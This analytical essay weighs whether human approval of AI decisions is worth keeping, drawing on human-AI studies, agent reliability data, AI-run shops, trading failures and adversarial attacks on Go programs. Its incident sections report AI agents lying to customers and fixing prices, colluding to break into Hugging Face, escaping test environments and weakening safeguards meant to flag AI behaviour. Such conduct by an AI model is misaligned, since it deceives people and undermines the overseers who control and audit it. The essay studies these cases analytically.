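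The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* warns that people who review AI work can gradually lose the skill to catch its errors. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may get worse at noticing a missing clause. This seems plausible, particularly for people who start their careers as reviewers and never learn to do the work themselves, but nobody has measured it.

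### Do people improve a stronger AI's decisions?

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling an AI that was right. Whether they help on balance depends largely on whether they or the AI are better at the task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

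Vaccaro and her co-authors give the example of two tasks tested with the same experimental design. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together only 69 percent. The researchers suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

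Most of those AI systems were simple by today's standards, but the pattern has held. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone. Results also vary widely between tasks.

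Medical trials of the past year mostly show no reliable advantage for doctors using AI over AI alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American physicians real cases that general practitioners had referred to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 made better plans than those without AI, but scored below leading AI models working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors with AI were not reliably better than the AI alone. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, mentions an exception, a study in which doctors who reviewed ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT reviewed the doctors' diagnoses, the result was worse than ChatGPT's own.

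*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how giving people the final say can cause more errors than it prevents. The study analysed over 41,000 judgments on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines, where the AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of cases, the AI was right and the person initially disagreed, and people adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time. In 13 percent of cases, the AI was wrong and the person disagreed, and people kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time.

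In 100 decisions, people correct about 10 of the AI's errors but overrule it about 14 times when it is right. If both mistakes do equal harm, the actor would do better to follow the AI. But if acting on a wrong decision does at least a third more harm than overruling a right one, it should keep the human veto. Paying a fraudster may do a hundred times as much harm as paying an honest supplier a day late, and in that case even a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI is worth having.

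The averages in these studies don't settle whether to keep approval, because most experiments count every mistake roughly equally, while the main purpose of approval is to stop the few that do great harm. Wu and colleagues also found that physicians' plans would have beaten the AI's if the physicians had kept their own ideas and included the good AI recommendations they left out.

However, approval is a poor way to draw on that knowledge because an approver sees only what the AI proposes. In the same study, more than 80 percent of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test the patient needed. Similarly, a manager can reject a bad contract but won't be asked about a good one the AI never considered.

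### Which approvals protect an actor?

The rule and the catch rates above show how much the value of sign-off can vary. Every row of the table uses a 0.1 percent chance of harm. The first three rows use results from Anthropic's study. The fourth applies the study's result to a much larger loss, and the last assumes that a careful expert would catch half of what the classifier misses.

| Approval | Loss if harmful | Extra share of harm caught | Value per check |
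|---|---|---|---|
| Routine command, no other check | $10,000 | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| The same, after 50 prompts | $10,000 | 5% | $0.50 |
| Routine command, behind a classifier | $10,000 | 0.6% | $0.06 |
| Major change, quick glance behind a classifier | $10 million | 0.6% | $57 |
| Major change, careful expert behind a classifier | $10 million | 5.5% | $550 |

An actor with a good automatic check loses almost nothing by dropping approval of frequent, low-stakes or reversible actions, and it may become safer if its reviewers often overrule correct decisions. Auto mode removes these same approval prompts, so the 25 percent rise in output that Anthropic reports probably came with little loss of safety. Without an automatic check, dropping the prompts is riskier, since even an inattentive reviewer catches some harmful commands.

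Human approval is most valuable when a mistake would be very expensive or impossible to undo, and when the reviewer has the time and knowledge to find it. In the last row of the table, an hour of an expert's time would easily pay for itself unless the delay is costly. Having people approve plans also seems worth keeping while agents still misunderstand what people want, because it is infrequent and catches misunderstandings early. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve a company's customers.

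For the freight brokers, the manager's signature on a €12,000 contract with a familiar haulier adds little if software has already checked the price and the haulier. Her review of a two-year exclusive deal could save the firm if she reads the contract. An approval log can't show whether she does, because a 97 percent approval rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that she has stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. The broker could use this test to measure the share of errors she catches before deciding whether to stop requiring her approval.

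## What goes wrong when no person checks the work?

Once the first freight broker stops requiring its manager's approval, one mistake can lead directly to others. If its AI misreads a delivery date, it may book the wrong lorry, sign a contract for it, pay the invoice and record the job as a success. The cost depends largely on how often the AI makes mistakes and whether anything alerts it to them.

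### How errors build up

Suppose a job takes n steps, each step has a chance p of going wrong, and a single error ruins the job. If errors are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that the whole job succeeds is:

(1 − p)^n

If a shipment takes 100 steps and the AI gets 1 percent of steps wrong, it completes about 37 percent of shipments (0.99^100) correctly.

| Errors per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
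|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

High reliability is much harder to reach than success half the time. If an AI succeeds on half of the jobs that would take a person ten hours, and every hour of work carries the same risk of failure, it succeeds 80 percent of the time only on jobs of up to 3.2 hours, and 99 percent only on jobs of up to nine minutes.

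METR calls such lengths time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives them for 50 and 80 percent success on software tasks, but not for 99 percent, which would take many more tasks to measure. The 80 percent figure isn't a fully separate measurement, because METR fits one simple curve to all the results. Doing better on the hardest tasks can therefore even lower a model's 80 percent horizon (METR, 2026). The evidence is thinnest for high reliability, which an actor needs to know about if it wants to drop human approval.

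The formula gives too low a success rate for an AI that can correct its own errors. If the freight AI corrects nine in ten of its errors in time, its effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and it completes 90 percent of shipments instead of 37 percent. Self-correction works best when a mistake shows up quickly, as when a program fails a test or a bank rejects a payment. If the AI chooses a bad haulier, it gets no such signal until the cargo goes missing.

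Some mistakes also make later ones more likely. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs and found that quality problems accumulated. In such work, p rises as the job goes on, even if the agent passes every test along the way.

The formula also overstates how much second attempts and second opinions help, because the same model tends to fail on the same tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, where it succeeds about half the time. It always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If attempts were independent, three tries at a task would produce at least one success 87.5 percent of the time. With METR's pattern, and assuming even odds on the mixed tasks, the figure would be only 62.5 percent.

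This matters most to an actor whose only reviewers are copies of the model that did the work. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors. Only 1 percent of errors would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but at least 5 percent would if half of each reviewer's misses came from a shared blind spot.

Shared flaws also make failures happen together. If a broker signs a thousand contracts a year and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being bad, it will sign about ten bad ones a year and almost never more than twenty. If the errors come from one flaw in the model, it may sign none for years and then hundreds in a week. The long-run average could be the same, but only the second pattern is likely to bankrupt the firm.

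Such a flaw can stay hidden until conditions change. An AI that has priced 100,000 shipments well may misprice new ones when a strike closes a port. This kind of failure outside familiar conditions is called brittleness, and it is hard to predict because an AI's skills don't come in the combinations people expect. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A manager who sees a new employee handle difficult contracts well can reasonably trust him with easy ones, but the same inference is risky with an AI.

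### How often do agents succeed unaided?

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence from real work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without human help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

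Researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so these figures don't isolate improvements in the models. The figures also lack a human benchmark, and a person would have failed some of the research tasks too, because the idea behind them was bad.

An actor that delegates everything to AI loses the successes that depend on human help. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved a human intervention, which suggests that this loss can be large. Suppose agents complete 35 percent of such tasks alone and would complete 70 percent with people's help. An actor that removed people would then need twice as many attempts to complete as many tasks, plus some automatic way to tell the successes from the failures. However, many of these interventions were probably corrections or hints rather than approvals, so the power to veto finished work wouldn't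 have had the same effect.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using Claude in November 2025. When businesses sent requests through Anthropic's programming interface (API), Claude succeeded about 60 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, 50 percent on tasks of about 3.5 hours, and 45 percent on tasks of five hours or more. In conversations on Claude.ai, where users can correct the AI as it works, success fell much more slowly with task length and would reach 50 percent at about 19 hours.

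The two groups aren't strictly comparable, so we can't conclude that human correction makes tasks five times longer feasible. API customers pick work that suits automation, while people on Claude.ai pick work that benefits from going back and forth, and both presumably avoid tasks they expect to fail. The API sample also contained only single exchanges, so we can learn little from it about agents that can test and revise their own work. The 19-hour figure comes from extending a straight line, and Claude itself judged both whether each task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. A fair test would randomly assign tasks from the same pool to the two groups.

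Still, part of the gap probably comes from people correcting the AI's work, as Appel and colleagues suggest. In a later study, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to succeed even though they attempted more valuable tasks. If the skill of the person steering the AI affects the outcome, removing that person would make results worse.

AI looks more capable on benchmarks than in use inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two by the length of the longest tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. An extrapolation from METR's benchmark put this length at 26.7 hours for the most capable models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure implied by OpenAI's internal data, which would be only about 12 minutes. His comparison relies on converting between different measures of ability, and critics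 have pointed out that real assignments can include impossible tasks. But even if the gap is a tenth of his estimate, it would matter a great deal to a firm deciding what to leave unchecked.

One likely reason for the gap is that benchmark tasks are tidy. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. An automatic check wouldn't have caught that last mistake if the same model had written the check.

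### Businesses run by AI

A shop is a useful test because its bank balance doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of success. For *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The AI lost money. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

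Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with stronger models and better tools. The shop now made a profit, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. Requiring the AI to research prices and delivery times before it answered a request helped. A second AI, acting as chief executive, was supposed to impose financial discipline but helped less. It approved the shopkeeper AI's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both were Claude models, so the reviewer may have shared the worker's weakness.

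Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated business that can test models repeatedly under the same conditions. In the first version, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than a human player. But in some runs, a model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. In one run, a model tried to report a routine $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In February 2026, Andon found that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in a later version. It did so partly by lying to customers about refunds and fixing prices with competitors, which would expose a real firm to lawsuits and fines that the simulation doesn't count.

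Real shops run by AI have done less well. Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by an AI called Luna, had no customers and was losing money fast when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In Stockholm, an AI called Mona runs a café that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many of those days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

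These results show that AI can't yet be relied on to run a small retail business profitably, but they are weaker evidence about the value of human approval, because nobody ran an identical shop in which a person had to approve the AI's decisions. A manager with a veto might have stopped some bad purchases but couldn't have brought in customers, and many new cafés run entirely by people also lose money.

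In August 2026, Andon Market dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the store's AI manager, had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna only recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out, and that agents find it hard to act without direct prompts. So the store depended on people to prompt Luna to act as well as to approve its decisions. Under full delegation, Luna might have kept the employee on.

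AI seems to do better at narrower jobs. In Anthropic's *project deal* (2026), Claude agents traded small items for the company's staff. One had permission to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself and tried to buy 19 ping-pong balls for $3. A bad deal of that size costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to have a person approve it first.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, automated one function, customer service, on a far larger scale. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time employees. The average time to resolve a problem fell from 11 minutes to less than two. But in May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could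 always reach a human.

Klarna's retreat was only partial, since it kept automating ordinary requests and paid people to handle the rest. In November 2025 the company said its assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved $60 million. The figures don't show what the drop in quality cost, but Klarna evidently thought it was more than the wages of some extra staff.

### Two expensive failures

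Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares when it introduced new trading software on August 1, 2012. A technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers, where old code began to run again. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The firm lost over $460 million and survived only through an emergency investment that gave the investors most of the company.

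The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, found that Knight had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Knight also lacked adequate automatic limits on how much it could risk. The episode wasn't a failure of AI, and having people approve every trade wouldn't have been practical. No person can review thousands of orders a second, which is why Knight's rivals also traded automatically. But a second check of the installation would have taken perhaps an hour, and even with only one chance in 10,000 of preventing such a loss, it would have been worth $46,000.

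The people who stepped in that morning made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old code to run there too. People whom an actor keeps only for emergencies may not understand the system well enough to help.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

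The assumption that agents act independently can be badly wrong. If each of the 1,200 agents had had a separate 1 percent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. But agents with similar training could communicate and build on each other's behaviour, and more than half took part.

OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

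Not all the harm from this incident should count against full delegation. OpenAI still has people set its research priorities and decide which models to release, so in those respects it is a restrained actor. Many restrained actors would also let agents work unattended in an environment they believed was sealed, since nobody could approve every action of 1,200 agents. Human sign-off could have helped at a few points, such as before an agent got access to anything outside the test, but the main failure was in the barriers that were supposed to make approval unnecessary.

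An actor's own AI agents can also weaken those barriers. EconoTimes reports that, according to a later OpenAI incident report, two of the company's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Having people approve changes to monitoring systems gives some protection against this, whereas an actor that delegates everything must rely on its remaining automatic checks to detect that one has stopped working.

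### Would the losses cancel the speed gain?

If dropping approval multiplies output by g, and extra failures destroy a share ℓ of it, the actor comes out ahead only when g × (1 − ℓ) is greater than 1. The largest loss it can bear is therefore:

ℓ = 1 − 1/g

Losses offset the gain from dropping human approval only if a rival that kept it would have avoided them. If dropping approval raises output by 25 percent, as Anthropic's figures for auto mode might suggest, these extra losses would have to reach 20 percent of output to cancel the gain. If an AI company's research as a whole speeds up by only 13 percent because computing power is limited, losing about 11.5 percent of output, or six weeks' work a year, would cancel it.

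By that measure, a two-week halt to all research would cancel about a third of the gain, and three such halts in a year would cancel nearly all of it. OpenAI lost less research time than that in its pause because the pause covered only part of the work and the company could use its chips for other things. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Computing for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but more work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. Work on weaker models is probably worth less, so the idle computing time understates the loss.

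For long or poorly defined tasks, ordinary failures may matter more than dramatic ones. If removing people halves the success rate from 70 to 35 percent, as in the example above, an actor that delegates everything has to make twice as many attempts to get the same number of successes. This could be feasible where each attempt uses few resources and a computer can recognise a good result. A broker that can send a customer's cargo only once would not be able to make up for the lower success rate this way.

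Average results are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters like Knight's. Suppose full delegation lets a firm grow 9 percent a year faster than an otherwise equal rival that keeps human approval, but gives it a 5 percent chance each year of a failure that destroys it. After ten years, about 40 percent of such firms will have failed, and the survivors will be 2.4 times the size of their rivals. An owner with a single firm might reasonably refuse that gamble. But if many firms in an industry take it, those that keep human approval will face some much larger competitors. A country can't easily accept such odds, because its people have no second country to replace it if it fails.

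### How quickly are better models reducing the losses?

OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but failures fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 percent. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, failures fell by a quarter, from 87 to 65 percent. At those rates, long research tasks would still need human help well into 2027, though progress may well speed up.

METR's benchmark suggests faster progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every four months. If errors occur at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling that length means halving the error rate. At that pace, models that fail a task 10 percent of the time today would fail it about 5 percent of the time in four months and a little over 1 percent in a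 year.

That forecast is most plausible for work that a computer can check, because developers can train models on the result. On November 9, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's broader results, including those on tasks that call for more judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

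The losses from dropping human approval will therefore probably shrink first in areas like routine programming, and more slowly in deciding what to build or whom to trust. The speed gained by dropping approval will also grow, because as AI gets faster, the approval step makes up a larger share of the total delay. Both trends increase the advantage of full delegation for checkable work.

Total losses could still rise while models improve. Greater ability can make a failure less likely but more harmful. A weaker set of agents, for example, probably couldn't have broken into Hugging Face. Actors also give better models more to do. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September, though part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive models. If the failure rate halves every four months but the number of unapproved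 actions triples in the same time, the number of failures grows by half.

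## Can rivals exploit a fully automated decision policy?

An AI that works without human approval makes some mistakes on its own. An opponent who can predict its behavior can cause more, and keep causing those that benefit the opponent.

The game of matching pennies shows the problem in its simplest form. Two players each put down a coin. If both coins show the same side, the first player wins €1 from the second, and otherwise the second wins €1 from the first. If the first player always shows heads, a second player who knows this can show tails and win every round. If the first player tosses the coin instead, the second will on average win half the rounds and gain nothing, whatever she does.

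She can therefore win €1 a round more against a player who always shows heads than against one who uses the best possible policy, the coin toss. This difference is the exploitability of always showing heads. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) formally defines exploitability for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Showing heads with probability q has an exploitability of |2q − 1|, so a player who shows heads 60 percent of the time can lose 20 cents a round on average.

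Playing safe means giving up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. If the second player shows heads 70 percent of the time, the first could win an average of 40 cents a round by always showing heads, whereas tossing his coin wins him nothing on average. But once she notices and switches to tails, he loses €1 a round. Poker programs sometimes compromise by planning as if the opponent will stick to her habit with some probability and otherwise play freely.

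A policy can be predictable without being exploitable. In the board game Go, both players see everything, so a perfect player could publish its reply to every position in advance without doing any worse. Similarly, hauliers gain nothing by refusing a freight AI that never raises its first offer, even though it is as predictable as one that always raises its offer after two refusals. Opponents profit from a policy if it reveals something that should stay hidden, such as which side of a coin a player has chosen, or if it contains a mistake they can trigger again. Randomness can help keep information hidden but doesn't correct mistakes.

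### How an opponent learns the policy

The cheapest way to exploit a fully automated policy is to probe it. Suppose the first broker's AI accepts any quote for a route below a secret maximum, which is somewhere between €1,000 and €2,000. A haulier quotes €1,500 on one small job. If the AI accepts, he quotes €1,750 on the next, and if it refuses, he quotes €1,250. He keeps halving the range this way, and after seven quotes he knows the maximum to within €8. A manager with a fixed limit would reveal it just as fast, unless she noticed the pattern. But the second broker's manager sees only contracts above €10,000, so the haulier could probe that broker's AI in the same way.

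An opponent with a stolen copy of the system can test millions of approaches without the owner seeing any of them. If the broker rents a public model, hauliers can rent the same one instead of stealing it. Their tests would be less accurate because they would lack the broker's private instructions and data. But a flaw in the model itself would work against every firm that uses it, so looking for one is more worthwhile.

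### What happened in Go

The best-known demonstration involves KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could see how the copy responded to any position but didn't use its internal parameters.

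Researchers first trained an adversary that won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo, playing without look-ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. A simple rule against passing early stopped this completely. They then trained a second adversary, which won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the second adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

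This adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

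KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. The old adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after more training it won 47 percent of games against the patched program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested more thorough defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training an adversary against each defended program. The win rates below aren't strictly comparable, because a program that examines more positions is harder to beat.

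| KataGo version or defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on known attacks (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More of the same training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary, trained separately against the program after its nine rounds, won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Still, Tseng and colleagues conclude in the version published in April 2025 that none of the defences withstood an attacker who could adapt.

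Ju, Wu and colleagues reported a more encouraging result the same year in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. A network that mixes two designs cut the ring attack's estimated success rate from 70 to 24 percent. They measured this on 24 recorded games, so it shows resistance to a known attack but not to an opponent who trains against the new network.

Recent work on other games also finds that strong play doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), card-game programs that were closely matched when they played each other differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to beat them, though the study trained only one such opponent for each program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several training methods on a two-player game, and opponents trained to exploit the resulting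 policies eventually beat those from every method more than half the time. Methods that train against varied opponents did better than the rest.

More training can make an AI less exploitable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that opponents trained to beat an AI at Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, won about 1 unit a round against an early version and 0.25 against later ones. An AI can also be good enough in practice even if it can still be exploited. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that competed in the public rankings of an online strategy game for two months. It came first every week and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, although the first had 256 games in which to find a weakness. People playing by hand are a much milder test than a program trained against a copy of the AI, but they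 may be the only opponents many businesses face.

Outside games, *Position* (2025) describes a similar cycle in machine learning, where researchers defend against one kind of attack and others then find a way around the defence. For current AI agents, *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attackers can adapt to whatever defence a developer deploys, and that restricting what agents can act on works better than trying to recognise malicious text.

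### Two traders and a pricing program

In 2007, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately found a flaw in a program run by the broker Timber Hill. The program offered to buy and sell certain shares on the Oslo exchange all day and profited from the difference between the two prices. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper that the program's behaviour was fairly obvious after a few trades against it.

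The Norwegian Supreme Court's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes a flaw in an automated trading program. For some rarely traded shares, the program raised both its buying and selling prices after every purchase, however small. A trader could therefore buy a large block of shares, push the price up with a few tiny purchases and sell everything back at the higher price.

Suppose the program sells shares at 100 kroner, buys them at 99, and raises both prices by half a krone each time a trader buys. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 and then makes five purchases of 10 shares each, at prices from 100.5 to 102.5. He has now spent 105,075 kroner, and the program's buying price has risen to 102. If it takes all 1,050 shares at that price, he receives 107,100 kroner and makes 2,025, before fees, in a few minutes. In practice the program lowered its price as the traders sold, and they sometimes lost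 money.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 such episodes and the other with 30, between November 2007 and March 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or about $75,000 in total at the time. In 2010 the Oslo district court convicted both of market manipulation, gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated most of the gains. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

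All five judges thought the trades fitted the wording of the ban on market manipulation. The majority acquitted the traders, with some doubt, because they had acted openly, were small and had done little harm to the market. The majority added that a firm may reasonably accept some losses to people who work out how its program behaves, since a better program could cost more than it saves. By that reasoning, losses like these are a normal cost of automation, and a firm can't count on the courts to recover the money.

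Judge Tønder argued in his dissent that a human trader would soon have realised that this way of trading kept losing money. The program couldn't correct itself, so the losses continued for months until the people responsible for it noticed. His argument is plausible, but it supports having someone review the results rather than approve each trade, which would have been far too slow for a firm that quotes prices all day.

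### When it pays to be predictable

In the cases so far, the opponent gains from knowing what the AI will do. But in a confrontation, the side that can't back down may gain if its rival knows this. The standard model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Suppose two states claim the same strait and each can hold its course or yield. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

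| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A holds | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither state can commit in advance, there is an equilibrium in which each holds at random one time in ten. They then collide 1 percent of the time, and each loses 0.1 on average. Suppose A visibly hands control to a machine that always holds and nobody can recall in time. B then does best to yield, losing 1 instead of 10, and A gains 1. A human commander with a veto would weaken the threat, because B might hope she hesitates.

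How much the machine adds depends on how likely B thinks the commander is to yield. If B puts that probability at h, holding is worth h − 10(1 − h) to B and yielding is worth −(1 − h), so B should hold only if h is above 0.9. A commander whom B expects to stand firm one time in five is therefore enough to deter B. If a collision were worth −2 to B instead of −10, B would hold whenever h was above 0.5 and would challenge the same commander. In this model, automatic commitment adds more in disputes with moderate stakes, such as price wars, than in disputes that risk disaster, unless the danger of disaster makes B nearly certain that the commander would yield.

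The commitment is also risky. If B misses the signal, doubts it or has built the same machine, both sides hold. If B fails to yield with probability m, A's expected payoff is 1 − 11m, which is better than the −0.1 from the random equilibrium only if m is below 10 percent. A rival that knows the fixed trigger can also act just short of it without provoking a response. If the machine responds only to ships within twelve miles of the coast, B can safely keep its ships at thirteen.

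The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, went on duty in 1985 to ensure the country could retaliate even if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, the leadership could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the General Staff, it would allow the launch of command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

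Accounts differ on whether the system could launch without a person. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, said that a small crew in a deep bunker decided whether to launch the command rockets, and that the Soviets had considered a fully automatic version but not built it. Some other former officials described a system that could launch by itself. If Yarynich was right, the most famous example of an automatic threat still required human approval to launch.

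Perimeter is also poor evidence that automation makes rivals yield, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and a rival can't yield to a threat it doesn't know about. Most Americans first heard of it in 1993, when the nuclear-weapons expert Bruce Blair wrote about it. Yarynich thought it was valuable for another reason, that it reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch at the first warning. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether the warning was false. If Yarynich was right, an automatic system later in the process gave people more time to decide, though no crisis ever tested this.

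### Can automatic defences replace a person?

An actor that delegates every decision can make itself harder to exploit in several ways without bringing back human approval. The simplest is to randomise. Suppose the broker's AI audits every invoice above €5,000, so hauliers pad invoices just below that. If padding earns a haulier €200 and getting caught costs him €800, he gains 200(1 − a) − 800a on average when the AI audits a random share a of invoices. Auditing one in five invoices, whatever their size, removes the profit from padding. Software can do this better than people, who are bad at behaving randomly. But randomising wouldn't have helped KataGo, which misjudged the ring whichever move it chose, and it would undermine a commitment like the one in chicken.

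Frequent retraining works against attacks the defender has already seen. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues spent 18 times as much computing power on finding attacks as on training KataGo to resist them. A defender who notices an attack can therefore repair the flaw with relatively little computing power, but the attacker can then look for another. The harm to the defender depends on how much the attacker earns before each repair, and the attacker in Timber Hill's case had months.

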